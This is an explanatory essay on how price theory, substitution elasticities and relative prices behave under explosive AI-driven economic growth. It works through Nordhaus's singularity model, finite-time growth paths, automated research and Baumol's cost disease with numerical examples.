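# Price theory under explosive economic growth

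## What price theory says and what explosive growth means

Price theory is the part of economics that explains choices by relative prices, substitution, and marginal costs and benefits. A relative price is the price of one thing measured in units of another. For example, an hour of a plumber's time might cost twenty loaves of bread. "Marginal" refers to one more unit. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, describes price theory as using people's responses to market prices to study what market economies produce, how they produce it and who gets it. The core of the theory dates from the early 1870s, when William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras and Carl Menger separately worked out that the value of one more unit of a thing depends on how much of it a person already has.

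Economists have mostly used and tested price theory in economies that grow by a few percent a year. Some now take seriously the possibility that artificial intelligence could raise growth to tens of percent a year, or make it keep accelerating. It isn't obvious that a theory built on small adjustments would still hold under such growth, or which parts of it would.

### One market and its price

Suppose a small town buys and bakes bread. The first loaf is worth $10 to its buyer, and the next four are worth $8, $6, $4 and $2. The first loaf costs $2 to bake, and the next four cost $3, $5, $7 and $9. At a price of $5.50, buyers want three loaves and bakers gain by baking three. At $4.50, buyers would still want three but bakers would make only two, so the price would tend to rise. At $6.50, one loaf would go unsold. Buyers compare a loaf's marginal benefit with the price, and bakers compare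 its marginal cost with the same price. The last loaf sold is therefore worth about what it costs to make, even though nobody has added up the town's benefits and costs.

The price rations the bread, since only buyers who value a loaf at $6 or more get one. It also rewards low-cost production. The baker who can make a loaf for $2 keeps $3.50, which gives others a reason to copy the method. The price carries information too. If a bad harvest adds $2 to the cost of every loaf, the price settles between $6 and $7, the town bakes two loaves, and one buyer drops out without needing to know anything about wheat.

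The three loaves are worth $24 to their buyers, who pay $16.50 for them. The price tracks the marginal value, the value of one more unit, and can be far from the value of all the units together. This is the usual answer to the old puzzle of why water is cheap and diamonds are expensive. People who already have plenty of water are paying only for a little more of it. In *The Marginal Revolution*, Cowen (2026) credits Galileo with the first known solution, in 1632, and goes on to argue that this style of reasoning is in decline. The same reasoning implies that people choosing among many goods should shift money toward whichever good yields more benefit per dollar at the margin, until the ratio of marginal benefit to price is the same for every good.

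Wages and rents follow the same logic. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain why competition should pay each input its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit. A rival firm will outbid an employer who pays less than that, and an employer who would have to pay more will stop using the input. As Cowen notes, few economists think that wages literally equal marginal products, because of bargaining power, laws and the difficulty of measuring what one worker adds. They use the equality as a starting point.

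Prices equal marginal values, then, under fairly demanding conditions. No buyer or seller can be large enough to move the price, the costs and benefits of a trade must fall on the people who make it, and there must be a market in the thing at all. The bread market shows how each condition can fail:

- Market power. A single baker who owns all the ovens and charges one price does best by selling two loaves at $8. The third loaf, worth $6 to somebody and costing $5, never gets baked.
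- External costs. If smoke from the ovens does $2 of harm to the neighbours per loaf, the third loaf really costs $7. The town bakes it anyway, for a buyer who values it at $6.
- Missing markets. A family may want to insure itself against a bad harvest ten years from now. If nobody sells such a contract, no price reflects that wish.

New ideas are another awkward case, and they are important for growth. If doubling all the machines and workers doubles output, then paying for machines and workers at their marginal products uses up all the output and leaves nothing for whoever designed the machines. Trammell and Korinek therefore warn that the usual reason to expect markets to pay inputs properly does not extend to the inputs of technological development.

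### Three claims to keep apart

"Does price theory still work?" bundles together three claims that can fail separately.

The response claim is that people still change what they buy, make and invest in when relative prices change. As Cowen points out, one can redescribe any choice after the fact as a weighing of margins. If the claim means only that, it cannot be false and is useless for forecasting. The version worth testing is that when relative prices change, quantities change noticeably and in a predictable direction.

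The guidance claim is that prices still steer those decisions well, so that what is profitable is roughly what is worth doing. In the smoky ovens example, the response claim is true but the guidance claim is false, since everybody reacts to the price of bread and the town still bakes too much of it.

The prediction claim is that reasoning from prices and substitution still helps an analyst work out what will happen. The economist Glen Weyl (2015), in *What Is “Price Theory”?*, defines the field almost entirely in these terms, as a way of reducing a rich and only partly specified model to a few prices that are enough to answer a simple question approximately. In *Price Theory*, Weyl (2019) concedes that economists have developed these approximations less formally than the tools of rival traditions, and calls for work on how accurate they are and over what range. An approximation that is accurate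 when a price moves by five percent may be inaccurate when the price falls a thousandfold. The prediction claim could therefore fail even in an economy where people respond to prices and prices guide them well.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how much people respond to a change in relative prices with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which people use two goods when their relative price changes by one percent. If bus rides become 1 percent cheaper relative to train rides and people take 2 percent more bus rides per train ride, σ is 2. The same definition covers inputs to production, such as machines and labour.

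Suppose somebody spends $50 on each of two goods, A and B, and the price of A halves relative to B. With a constant σ, the quantity of A they buy relative to B rises by a factor of 2 to the power σ. Spending is price times quantity, so their spending on A relative to B changes by a factor of 2 to the power (σ − 1).

| σ | Quantity of A relative to B after the price halves | A's share of spending | A's share if the price falls a thousandfold |
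|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | 41% | 3% |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 times as much | 67% | 99.9% |

When σ = 1, the rise in quantity exactly offsets the fall in price, so the good's expenditure share (the fraction of total spending that goes to it) doesn't change. When σ is below 1, the price falls proportionally more than the quantity rises, so the good that gets cheaper loses share, and economists call the two goods gross complements. When σ is above 1, the quantity rises proportionally more than the price falls, so that good gains share, and the two are gross substitutes. Trammell and Korinek give a historical example of each. Food and other goods are poor substitutes for one another, so people spent a smaller part of their income on food as it became plentiful. Factory goods are good substitutes for handmade ones, so their share of spending grew as they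 became plentiful.

The last column of the table shows why σ matters so much for very fast growth. At a modest price change, the three cases look fairly similar. After a thousandfold change, the good that has become nearly free takes up either almost none of the budget or almost all of it. In production, σ also determines whether an input is essential. If σ is at or below 1, output falls to zero when either input is missing, but if σ is above 1, producers can do without one of them. In the Yale economist William Nordhaus's model, whether growth explodes depends on whether σ is above or below 1.

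An estimate of σ from ordinary times might not hold after a huge price change, because σ need not stay constant. Trammell and Korinek allow that for capital and labour it may vary with how abundant each is. The definition of σ also leaves out the effect of income. It assumes that a person with twice the money would buy the same things in the same proportions, which is a poor description of people who are becoming much richer.

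### How fast is explosive?

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defines explosive growth as growth of world output above 30 percent a year. This is the usual benchmark, but others differ. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra used 20 to 30 percent as the mark of transformative AI, and *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) dates what it calls the singularity from when growth crosses 20 percent.

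| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Output after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

Output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, and Davidson notes that even China, while it was catching up, never sustained more than 10 percent. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects scenarios for an economy with advanced AI that run from 2.19 percent a year, barely above a historical trend of 2.07, through 18 percent to 30 percent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and the source of the 30 percent figure, thinks several doublings a year are quite possible, and even two would mean growth of 300 percent.

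Some authors define explosive growth by its shape, with no threshold for speed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any growth whose rate keeps rising. An economy growing at a steady 35 percent is explosive only by Davidson's 2021 definition, while one whose growth rises from 2 percent to 3 and keeps climbing is explosive only by the 2026 definition. This report uses "explosive" to mean growth above 30 percent a year and describes the shape of the path separately.

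### Three growth paths

The simplest path is fast but constant growth, with output doubling every two or three years, say. Trammell and Korinek, in the 2025 revision of their review, show how full automation could produce such growth. Suppose machines can do all the work, but production also needs land, which is in fixed supply and earns 5 percent of income. Output then grows 1/0.05 = 20 times as fast as technology improves. Today capital, the input that builds up as output grows, earns only about a third of income, so the multiple is about 1/(2/3) = 1.5. Technology that improves by 1.5 percent a year would therefore support growth of about 2 percent now and about 30 percent after automation.

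On another path, the growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite at every date. Aghion, Jones and Jones call this a Type I growth explosion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. It arises if machines build machines while the technology for building them also improves. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, robots double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. If that pattern continued, one robot would become 2, then 6, then 24, and about 40 million after ten years. Nordhaus's model also produces this type of growth.

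A finite-time singularity is a path whose equation gives infinite output at a definite date, and Aghion and colleagues call it a Type II explosion. Economists do not always keep it apart from endless acceleration: *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) remarks that the 2015 draft of Nordhaus's paper does not distinguish them. The mathematics is short. Let y be output relative to today, so that y starts at 1, and let the growth rate be proportional to output raised to a power b:

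growth rate = g₀ × y^b, and so dy/dt = g₀ × y^(1+b)

Here g₀ is the growth rate today. Now follow the quantity y^(−b), which also starts at 1. Differentiating it shows that it falls at the constant rate b × g₀, so it hits zero after

t* = 1 / (b × g₀)

and y^(−b) can be zero only if y is infinite. With b = 1 and initial growth of 3 percent, the date is 1/0.03, or about 33 years away. With b = 0.5 it is 67 years away. If b is zero, growth is constant and no such date exists.

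For most of this path, an observer would see only an economy that was doing well. With b = 1 and initial growth of 3 percent, the first doubling takes almost 17 years, the next about 8, and the one after that about 4. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the infinite series adds up to about 33 years. Growth passes 30 percent only in year 30, with a little over three years left.

Growth might rise with output, in Davidson's account, because more output feeds more people, who have more ideas, which raise output again. The long record loosely fits this feedback loop. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to go from 0.3 to 3 percent. A finite-time curve fitted to data going back to 10,000 BCE reaches infinity by 2047. Davidson also cites a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer of five regions long isolated from one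 another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, which would happen by chance one time in 120. But the ancient figures are very uncertain, and from about 1880 richer families in developed countries began having fewer children, which broke the loop. World growth since 1960 has been slower than the fitted curve implies, so 2047 is not worth much as a forecast unless machines take the place of the missing people. Davidson and colleagues simulate a similar case, in which software research is fully automated and 5 percent of the work in other sectors is automated, and their model reaches a singularity within six years.

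A rising growth rate does not prove that an economy's output will reach infinity at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that if the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the growing quantity, rather than with a power of it, growth accelerates forever without reaching infinity. Ord is writing about AI capability, but the same mathematics applies to output. The two patterns can look much alike over any finite stretch of data. Economists assume a power largely for convenience, and that assumption produces the finite date.

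### Reading the infinity

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects the infinity to happen. Physicists treat an infinity in a model as a sign that the model must break down there and something it left out must take over, and growth economists read theirs in much the same way. Davidson answers the complaint that infinite output is absurd by saying that every growth model applies only within bounds, and a model can be informative before it reaches them.

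The example above shows how the breakdown might happen. Two days before the singular date, output would be about 6,000 times its starting level and would have to double within one day. That level is already hard to believe. By Trammell and Korinek's figures, humanity uses energy at slightly less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface, so if energy use rose in proportion to output, the economy would need roughly all of that sunlight. Nordhaus is less worried by such limits, because the energy needed for a computation has fallen about as fast as computers have improved. Doubling output within a day seems to me the harder problem, though.

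 No firm can put up a factory in a day, let alone in the ever shorter intervals that follow.

Ord generalizes this point. Feedback runs in rounds that each take time, and a quantity that grows by finite steps can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it. The time per round must therefore shrink quickly toward zero. If it has a minimum, growth can become extremely fast, but the quantity doesn't reach infinity by any date. In that case, if each round adds a fixed proportion, growth settles at a high constant rate, which is the simplest of the three paths.

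Other omitted constraints would also limit growth. Aghion and colleagues list tasks that never get automated, ideas that get harder to find, and essential inputs that natural laws keep from improving much. Computing speed has risen about a hundred-billion-fold since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient. If production needs both, the slower improvement limits growth. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from the research group Epoch AI, questions the standard assumption that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion. Its author still thinks that automated research would probably bring a technological explosion.

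The equation therefore gives a date by which some limit outside the model must have taken hold. If the limit is an input that people can buy and sell, such as land or energy, its relative price should rise as the limit approaches. If the limit is a minimum building time, which no payment can shorten, it would show up instead in the real interest rate, the premium people pay to have goods now rather than later.

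## Nordhaus's model: how substitution can make growth explode

A scarce input holds back growth less when other inputs can easily replace it. In Nordhaus's model of the economic singularity, the outcome therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ.

Nordhaus starts with computing, where he estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. Some computer scientists extrapolate that trend to a singularity. Nordhaus replies that it has "no necessary implication" for total growth, because consumers need food as well as information, and producers also need labour, energy and materials. A sector adds to total growth in proportion to its share of spending. If computers account for 2 percent of spending and their makers become 10 percent more productive each year, that adds 0.2 percentage points to growth. Computing can speed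 up the whole economy only if it takes a growing share of what people buy or of what firms use in production.

### When consumers switch

Nordhaus takes consumers first. Suppose there are two goods, which he calls information and handicrafts. Producers make both from the same general-purpose input, and competition keeps each price equal to cost. Output per unit of input grows at a rate h₁ in information and h₂ in handicrafts. The rates in these formulas compound continuously. Spending then shifts as follows:

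1. The price of information relative to handicrafts falls at the rate h₁ − h₂, because its relative cost falls that fast.
2. By the definition of σ, the quantity of information people buy relative to handicrafts rises at σ(h₁ − h₂).
3. Spending on information relative to handicrafts therefore changes at σ(h₁ − h₂) − (h₁ − h₂), or (σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂).

In Nordhaus's example, σ is 1.25, productivity in information grows by 10 percent a year and productivity in handicrafts doesn't grow. The spending ratio then rises by 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 percent (not percentage points) a year. Nordhaus applies this to computers, whose relative price had been falling by about 10 percent a year. Computers made up about 2.0 percent of spending in 2000, and the formula gives 2.6 percent a decade later, almost exactly the actual share. But one share over one decade is weak evidence for this value of σ, since rising incomes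 could have produced the same increase.

If the case runs on for three centuries with nothing else changing, it looks like this:

| Years from the start | Information's share of spending | Growth it adds, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.26 |
| 100 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 200 | 75% | 7.5 |
| 300 | 97% | 9.7 |

Growth rises for the whole period but never exceeds 10 percent. Apart from any growth in the input, consumption grows at the average of h₁ and h₂, weighted by expenditure shares, and this average can't exceed the larger of the two rates. Shifting spending toward information changes the weights but not h₁. People consume the extra information, so it doesn't add to the input used to make next year's goods. If σ is below 1, the weights move the other way, and growth falls toward the handicraft rate.

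Economists call the resulting change in total growth the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who stressed the pessimistic case in which slow sectors take over spending. Nordhaus calls the optimistic case, in which fast sectors take over, "cost euphoria". His 2015 working paper treats cost euphoria as a possible singularity, although its algebra already has growth levelling off at the faster sector's rate. The January 2017 revision corrects this and attributes unbounded growth only to substitution in production. The distinction concerns whether growth levels off and has little to do with how fast it is. If productivity in the fast sector grew by 40 percent a year, consumers' choices alone could eventually raise total growth above Davidson's 30 percent threshold, but it would stay below 40 percent.

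### When producers switch

Nordhaus's model of production builds on the work of Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of computer science. In 1965 Simon predicted that computers would soon be able to do anything a person can do, and that productivity growth would not speed up much. Nordhaus thinks these predictions are hard to reconcile. Simon had assumed that capital's share of income would stay about constant, which rules out an acceleration.

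Nordhaus lets the share move. Output Y comes from labour L and information capital K, meaning computers, software and related equipment treated as one input. He counts every other input as labour. Technology A makes each unit of capital more effective and improves at a constant rate h, so the effective quantity of capital is AK. Society saves a fixed fraction s of output and turns it into new capital, while a fraction δ of the existing capital wears out each year:

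Y = F(AK, L)

dK/dt = sY − δK

F has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles output. If labour grows at rate n, the growth of output is

growth of Y = α × (h + growth of K) + (1 − α) × n

where α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1 percent. Under competition α is also capital's share of income, since firms pay each input its marginal product. Dividing the second equation by K shows that capital grows at s(Y/K) − δ. The long run therefore depends on what happens to α and to Y/K.

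Capital's share of income follows nearly the same algebra as the consumer case, except that here the relative quantity changes and the price responds. By the definition of σ, each 1 percent rise in effective capital relative to labour lowers capital's relative price by 1/σ percent. The ratio of capital's income to labour's therefore changes by 1 − 1/σ percent, so it falls when σ is below 1, stays constant when σ equals 1 and rises when σ is above 1.

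| σ between information capital and labour | Capital's share of income | Growth of output in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Falls toward 0 | n, the growth of labour |
| Equal to 1 | Stays at α | n + h × α/(1 − α) |
| Above 1 | Rises toward 100% | Rises without limit |

When σ is below 1, computers become so cheap that firms spend almost nothing on them, and further improvement barely raises output. For example, if σ is 0.5, capital starts with a third of income, and the amount of labour is fixed, then even an infinite supply of effective capital would raise output by only half.

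When σ equals 1, α is constant, and with a fixed savings rate capital eventually grows as fast as output. If g is that common rate, then g = α(h + g) + (1 − α)n, and solving for g gives the middle row of the table. With α at one third, h at 10 percent and a constant labour force, output grows by 5 percent a year forever, which is fast by historical standards but far from explosive.

When σ is above 1, α approaches 1 and labour drops out of the calculation. Output becomes nearly proportional to effective capital, so Y ≈ cAK, where c is a constant. Then Y/K ≈ cA, which means that output per machine grows at the rate h. Capital grows at s(Y/K) − δ, so it grows faster every year. Let x be the value of s(Y/K) at some date after labour has stopped mattering, and count t in years from then:

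growth of Y = h − δ + x × e^(ht)

The growth rate contains a term that itself grows exponentially. Adding up growth over time gives the level of output relative to its starting value:

Y(t)/Y(0) = exp[(h − δ)t + (x/h)(e^(ht) − 1)]

This is an exponential inside an exponential, and it is finite at every date. If h is 10 percent, x is 20 percent and we ignore wear, growth begins at 30 percent a year. The x term doubles about every 7 years, so growth reaches 50 percent after 7 years, 90 percent after 14 and 170 percent after 21, by which time output has multiplied by nearly 14 million. The growth rate rises at a pace set by h, which doesn't depend on output, whereas on a path where output becomes infinite in finite time, the growth rate rises with output.

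The model needs substitution, capital accumulation and technical progress to produce this result. Substitution keeps the supply of labour from limiting output. Accumulation sustains growth because output can be invested as capital, which produces more output. Steady technical progress then makes the growth rate keep rising, where it would otherwise settle at a constant (h = 0). In the consumer model, by contrast, the fast-improving good is never used as an input to production.

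### Seventy quiet years

The algebraic result surprised Nordhaus, so he simulated it, partly to check that the explosion wasn't a mistake or relevant only in "distant millennia". He held labour constant, let capital-augmenting technology improve by 10 percent a year and set σ at 1.25. Growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent. After about 70 years, it exceeds 200 percent, the top of his chart's scale. Wages also rise very fast, even as labour's share of income falls towards zero.

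The wait is long because σ is so close to 1. When σ is 1.25, the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises by only 0.2 percent for each 1 percent increase in effective capital per worker. For capital's share of income to rise from 20 to 80 percent, that ratio has to go from 1/4 to 4. This sixteenfold rise takes 16⁵, or about a million, times as much effective capital per worker. The next table gives the same calculation for other values of σ, with effective capital growing at a steady 15 percent a year.

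| σ | Increase in effective capital per worker needed to raise capital's share from 20% to 80% | Years at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18 trillion times | 203 |
| 1.25 | 1 million times | 92 |
| 1.5 | 4,096 times | 55 |
| 2 | 256 times | 37 |

In the full model, capital growth speeds up, so the waits are shorter. The spread between the waits is more useful than their lengths, because an economist who knew only that σ was above 1 would know that growth must eventually explode, but could be wrong about the date by more than a century. In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus adds that slower growth of effective capital also lengthens the wait greatly.

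Nordhaus published the final article in 2021 in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. The model spreadsheet in his 2021 data and code archive dates from October 2016, so he probably kept the simulation from the revision unchanged. Later economists also cite the 2021 article for the same mechanism, a supply-side explosion that requires capital and labour to be gross substitutes.

### What relative prices do in the model

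The economist Robin Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that growth accelerates in the model even though the rate of innovation never changes. The acceleration comes from a change in the mix of inputs. As information capital gets cheaper relative to labour, firms use more of it, for example by replacing a clerk with a program. Because σ is above 1, they also spend a larger share of their budgets on it. A larger share of the economy then consists of something that improves quickly and can be used to make more of itself.

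This explosion can happen only if people change what they buy and use when relative prices change, and do so on a scale that nobody has observed. In the σ = 1.25 case, firms must keep substituting capital for labor as readily as before while effective capital per worker rises a millionfold.

There are reasons to doubt that they could. Because Nordhaus counts land, energy, buildings and raw materials as "labour", σ above 1 means that computers can stand in for all of them. Producers could then, in the limit, make output from information capital alone. But Nordhaus writes in the revision that production of all goods and services requires scarce material inputs. If that is true at every level of technology, σ can't stay above 1 forever and the explosion must eventually hit a bottleneck. He thinks producers could overcome such limits because computing needs less and less energy, but it is less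 clear that they could make similar savings with houses or food.

Nordhaus separately considers whether machines can replace people altogether. He gives the example of an aircraft. Output per pilot doubles when the crew goes from two pilots to one, but when it goes from one to none, as in a drone, output no longer depends on pilots. He thinks steam and electricity mostly multiplied what workers could do, whereas a singularity requires machines that replace workers. He also allows that people may keep inventing new tasks as fast as machines take over the old ones. In his view, machines would clearly outpace people only if they automated the work of automation.

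The model leaves out some price responses. Its savings rate is fixed, so people don't save more or less when the return to saving changes. It also has only one kind of output, which can be either consumed or used as a machine, so the price of machines in terms of consumer goods never changes. Trammell and Korinek show that when machines and consumer goods are produced differently, the stock of machines can grow faster than consumption. Suppose machines can build more machines without labour, but making consumer goods still takes labour, with σ equal to 1 and capital earning a third of the income. If the stock of machines grows by 60 percent a year, consumption grows by a third of that, 20 percent. Labour keeps its two-thirds share of income from consumer goods, and machines keep getting cheaper relative to those goods. If σ in consumer goods were below 1, the stock of machines could grow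 explosively while consumption grew only as fast as improvements in labour productivity allowed. Explosive growth of the capital stock therefore depends on the elasticity in the industries that make capital goods.

### When prices change σ

Nordhaus treats σ as given by technology. Growth explodes in his model only if σ is above 1, and most estimates for today's economy put it near or below 1. Trammell and Korinek describe how an economy could move from there to the explosive case without any breakthrough, because rising wages can make it worth building machines that were too expensive before.

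Suppose engineers already know how to build a robot that does everything a worker does, and it costs $1 million. Firms can also spend the money on ordinary equipment, which earns a third of income and makes workers more productive. When equipment is scarce, $1 million of it adds more to output than a robot would, and nobody builds robots. As firms accumulate equipment, each further unit adds less, while wages rise because every worker has more to work with. In Trammell and Korinek's model, firms start building robots once equipment per worker passes

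cost of a robot × α/(1 − α)

where α is now the share of income that goes to equipment. With α at one third this comes to $500,000 per worker. From then on capital and labour are perfect substitutes at the margin, since a firm can always add a robot in place of a person. As long as technology also keeps improving, growth accelerates in much the way Nordhaus describes.

An economist who measured σ before that point would correctly get a value of 1, which is too low for Nordhaus's explosion. But the estimate would be a poor guide to what happens next, because the relative price of labour would not yet have reached the level at which firms adopt the other technology. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if wages keep rising, full automation will probably happen eventually, as long as it is possible at any finite cost. Cheaper robots would make it happen sooner.

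Prices also influence which technologies people invent. While labour is the scarce input, inventors profit from making workers more productive, and Trammell and Korinek think this is why technical progress since the Industrial Revolution has mostly raised the productivity of labour. Once machines can substitute for workers, inventors profit more from improving the machines. Nordhaus assumes that all progress improves capital, but by this reasoning inventors would have a reason to focus on capital only after substitution had become easy.

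### When automated research drives growth

Nordhaus knew that growth could explode in another way. Knowledge raises output, and output funds more research, so if doubling the resources spent on research more than doubles the flow of new knowledge, the growth rate tends to infinity. He set this mechanism aside because it required research to be free of diminishing returns, an assumption he found unattractive, and because productivity growth had not been accelerating. AI that does research has led economists to reconsider the mechanism, this time with diminishing returns included.

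Trammell and Korinek's version runs as follows. Let A now stand for technology in general and L for the number of researchers. Then

growth of A = constant × L^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. It would be 1 if doubling their number doubled the speed, and it is lower if they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for results. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. With human researchers, A can grow steadily only if L keeps growing, and its long-run growth rate is λ/β times that of the research population.

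If capital can do the research, K takes the place of L in the formula. Capital grows along with output, and output grows with A, so the growth rate of technology becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). This has the same form as the equation for a finite-time singularity, with the power b equal to λ − β. If λ is larger than β, A becomes infinite at a definite date, even though workers and machines are still gross complements in the factories. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate of technology falls as A rises.

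Published estimates of λ/β fall on both sides of 1. For the economy as a whole, Trammell and Korinek cite a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that puts the ratio at about one third. Automating research would then raise long-run growth only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Another study found that the average ability of researchers fell as their numbers grew, and correcting for this raises the ratio to about three fifths. The correction is relevant because a laboratory can run many copies of its best model instead of hiring less able researchers. For software efficiency, the ratio appears to exceed 1. For semiconductors it is around 5, but this assumes that progress in other industries did not help chip designers.

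A burst of growth is still possible with a ratio below 1. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with software as capable and efficient as the human brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. Spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2 percent of American GDP, so firms could increase it many times over before they ran short of workers to make chips.

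Automation of production and automation of research also reinforce each other. If capital's share in production is α and capital can do all the research, the condition for a finite-time singularity loosens from λ > β to λ/(1 − α) > β. At Bloom and colleagues' estimate, α would have to exceed two thirds, about twice its present level. Here σ equals 1 in production, the case in which growth stays constant in Nordhaus's model. Research can therefore make growth explode without the easy substitution in production that his model requires, although machines still have to replace people in research.

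In Nordhaus's model, prices change the mix of inputs, and the new mix speeds up growth. When research drives growth, prices determine how much research people fund, which can prevent an explosion that is technically possible. An innovator profits from a better process only until somebody else improves on it. If innovations arrived ever faster, that period would shrink toward zero, and so would the incentive to invest. Trammell and Korinek point out that in many models of this type, capital is already the only input to research, yet growth stays steady because innovations must arrive slowly enough to be worth making. In one such model, by Aghion and colleagues, partly automating research even lowers growth.

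That argument depends on who pays for research and how they earn the money back. A government, or a firm that uses its own inventions across many products, might continue research after an independent inventor had given up. Still, the argument shows how people could respond to prices exactly as the theory predicts and be guided badly by them, because an inventor's revenue does not include an idea's value to everyone who later builds on it.

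Davidson and colleagues separate two feedback loops that the single formula combines. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research speeds up progress in others, as when better chips allow more software research. In the economic loop, higher output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither is strong enough by itself. This is how their simulation can reach a singularity with so little automation outside software research. They also find that bottlenecks don't change this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

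The economic loop depends on whether those who receive the extra income choose to spend it on research. The technological loop could operate with very little change in spending. If better software lets existing chips do the work of twice as many researchers, research effort doubles at the same cost. A forecaster who watched only expenditure shares, which are central to Nordhaus's model, might miss this loop.

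### When production supplies the data

Trammell and Korinek raise the possibility that researchers learn partly from experience in production. If so, even a huge number of brilliant AI researchers would eventually have to wait for the wider economy to generate more information. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) build a model around this idea in *Data-Driven Automation*.

Output in their model comes from many tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. How good machines are at a task depends on data, which people and machines generate by doing the work. Workers therefore help train the machines that can replace them. For example, a call centre produces recordings that a developer can use to train a system to answer calls.

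A firm automates a task when a machine can do it for less than a worker, so the timing depends on wages and the price of computing as well as on data. Suppose a worker is paid $40 an hour and handles 10 cases, at $4 each, while computing capacity that rents for $500 an hour handles 100 cases, at $5 each. The firm keeps the worker. If more data raise the machine's output to 150 cases, its cost falls to $3.33 a case and the firm automates. If the rental price of computing then rose to $700, the machine's cost would be $4.67 a case and the firm would return to the worker. Farboodi and colleagues find that, with a fixed stock of capital, people keep a long tail of tasks that machines could do, because computing is worth more in other uses.

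With capital fixed, automation is therefore slow in the end, even if it starts quickly. If firms can also accumulate capital, output reaches infinity in finite time, even if tasks are strong complements, additional data bring steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out fast. Farboodi and colleagues note that, unlike in Nordhaus's model, labour and capital need not be gross substitutes at any particular moment. People and machines are perfect substitutes within each task, and as automation spreads from task to task, this substitutability eventually determines how the whole economy behaves. As with the million-dollar robot, an elasticity estimated from national data could stay at or below 1 until late in the process.

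Firms in this model respond to every change in wages and in the rental price of computing, yet the market still steers automation in the wrong direction. When a firm assigns capital to a task, it counts the value of the output but ignores the data that the work adds to the common stock. Like the baker's smoke, these data are a side effect that the firm ignores, but they are usually a benefit. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the tasks with the least data limit total output, so a planner would put more capital into them early on, accepting lower output for a while in order to learn faster. If tasks are close substitutes, a planner would concentrate capital even more heavily than the market does on tasks where data are already plentiful.

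## What people spend on when some goods become almost free

When a good becomes almost free, people may end up spending most of their budgets on it or almost nothing, depending on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between it and other goods. This elasticity also largely determines how much they gain from the fall in price.

### A thousandfold fall in price

A household has $100 a week and spends half on computing and half on care. Both cost $1 a unit, so the household buys 50 units of each. The price of computing then falls to a tenth of a cent, while the household's income and the price of care stay the same. This takes about nine years if the price falls 53 percent a year, the rate Nordhaus estimated for computation.

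If σ is constant, the ratio of spending on computing to spending on care is multiplied by (1/1,000)^(1 − σ). If σ is 0.5, this factor is about 0.03, so the household spends 3 cents on computing for every dollar it spends on care. It gets 61 times as much computing as before. It also gets almost twice as much care, because most of the money it used to spend on computing now goes to care.

To put both gains into one number, economists compare the cost of living before and after. For these preferences, the new cost relative to the old is

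P = [½ × (1/1,000)^(1 − σ) + ½]^(1/(1 − σ))

and real consumption rises by a factor of 1/P. When σ is exactly 1, P is the square root of 1/1,000.

| σ | Computing's share of spending | Computing bought | Care bought | Real consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 61 times as much | 1.9 times as much | 3.8 times as high |
| 1 | 50% | 1,000 times as much | Unchanged | 32 times as high |
| 2 | 99.9% | 1,998 times as much | 1/500 as much | 500 times as high |

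With σ at 2, the household almost gives up care and spends nearly all its budget on computing. With σ at 0.5, it soon gains little from cheaper computing. A second thousandfold fall in price would raise its real consumption by only another 6 percent, and even free computing would raise it to no more than four times the original level.

Computing takes up only 3 percent of the budget in that case because the household has so much of it that one more unit is worth a tenth of a cent. The weekly bill of about $3 doesn't measure how much the household depends on computing. Since σ is below 1, losing computing altogether would still be a disaster for it.

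### Baumol's cost disease

The price of care hasn't changed in dollars, but it has risen a thousandfold relative to the price of computing. Baumol's "cost disease" is this kind of rise in the relative price of goods and services whose production improves slowly. *Why Are Plumbers Paid More in the US?* (Lemoine, 2026) gives the standard explanation that employers in different sectors compete for the same workers.

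Suppose an hour's work produces either one lamp or one haircut. New machines then let a lamp maker produce ten lamps an hour, and lamp makers' hourly wage rises to ten lamps. Barbers now have to earn about as much, or they will leave to make lamps. A haircut therefore costs ten lamps, although barbers work as they did before. Lemoine thinks productivity gains also spread through demand.

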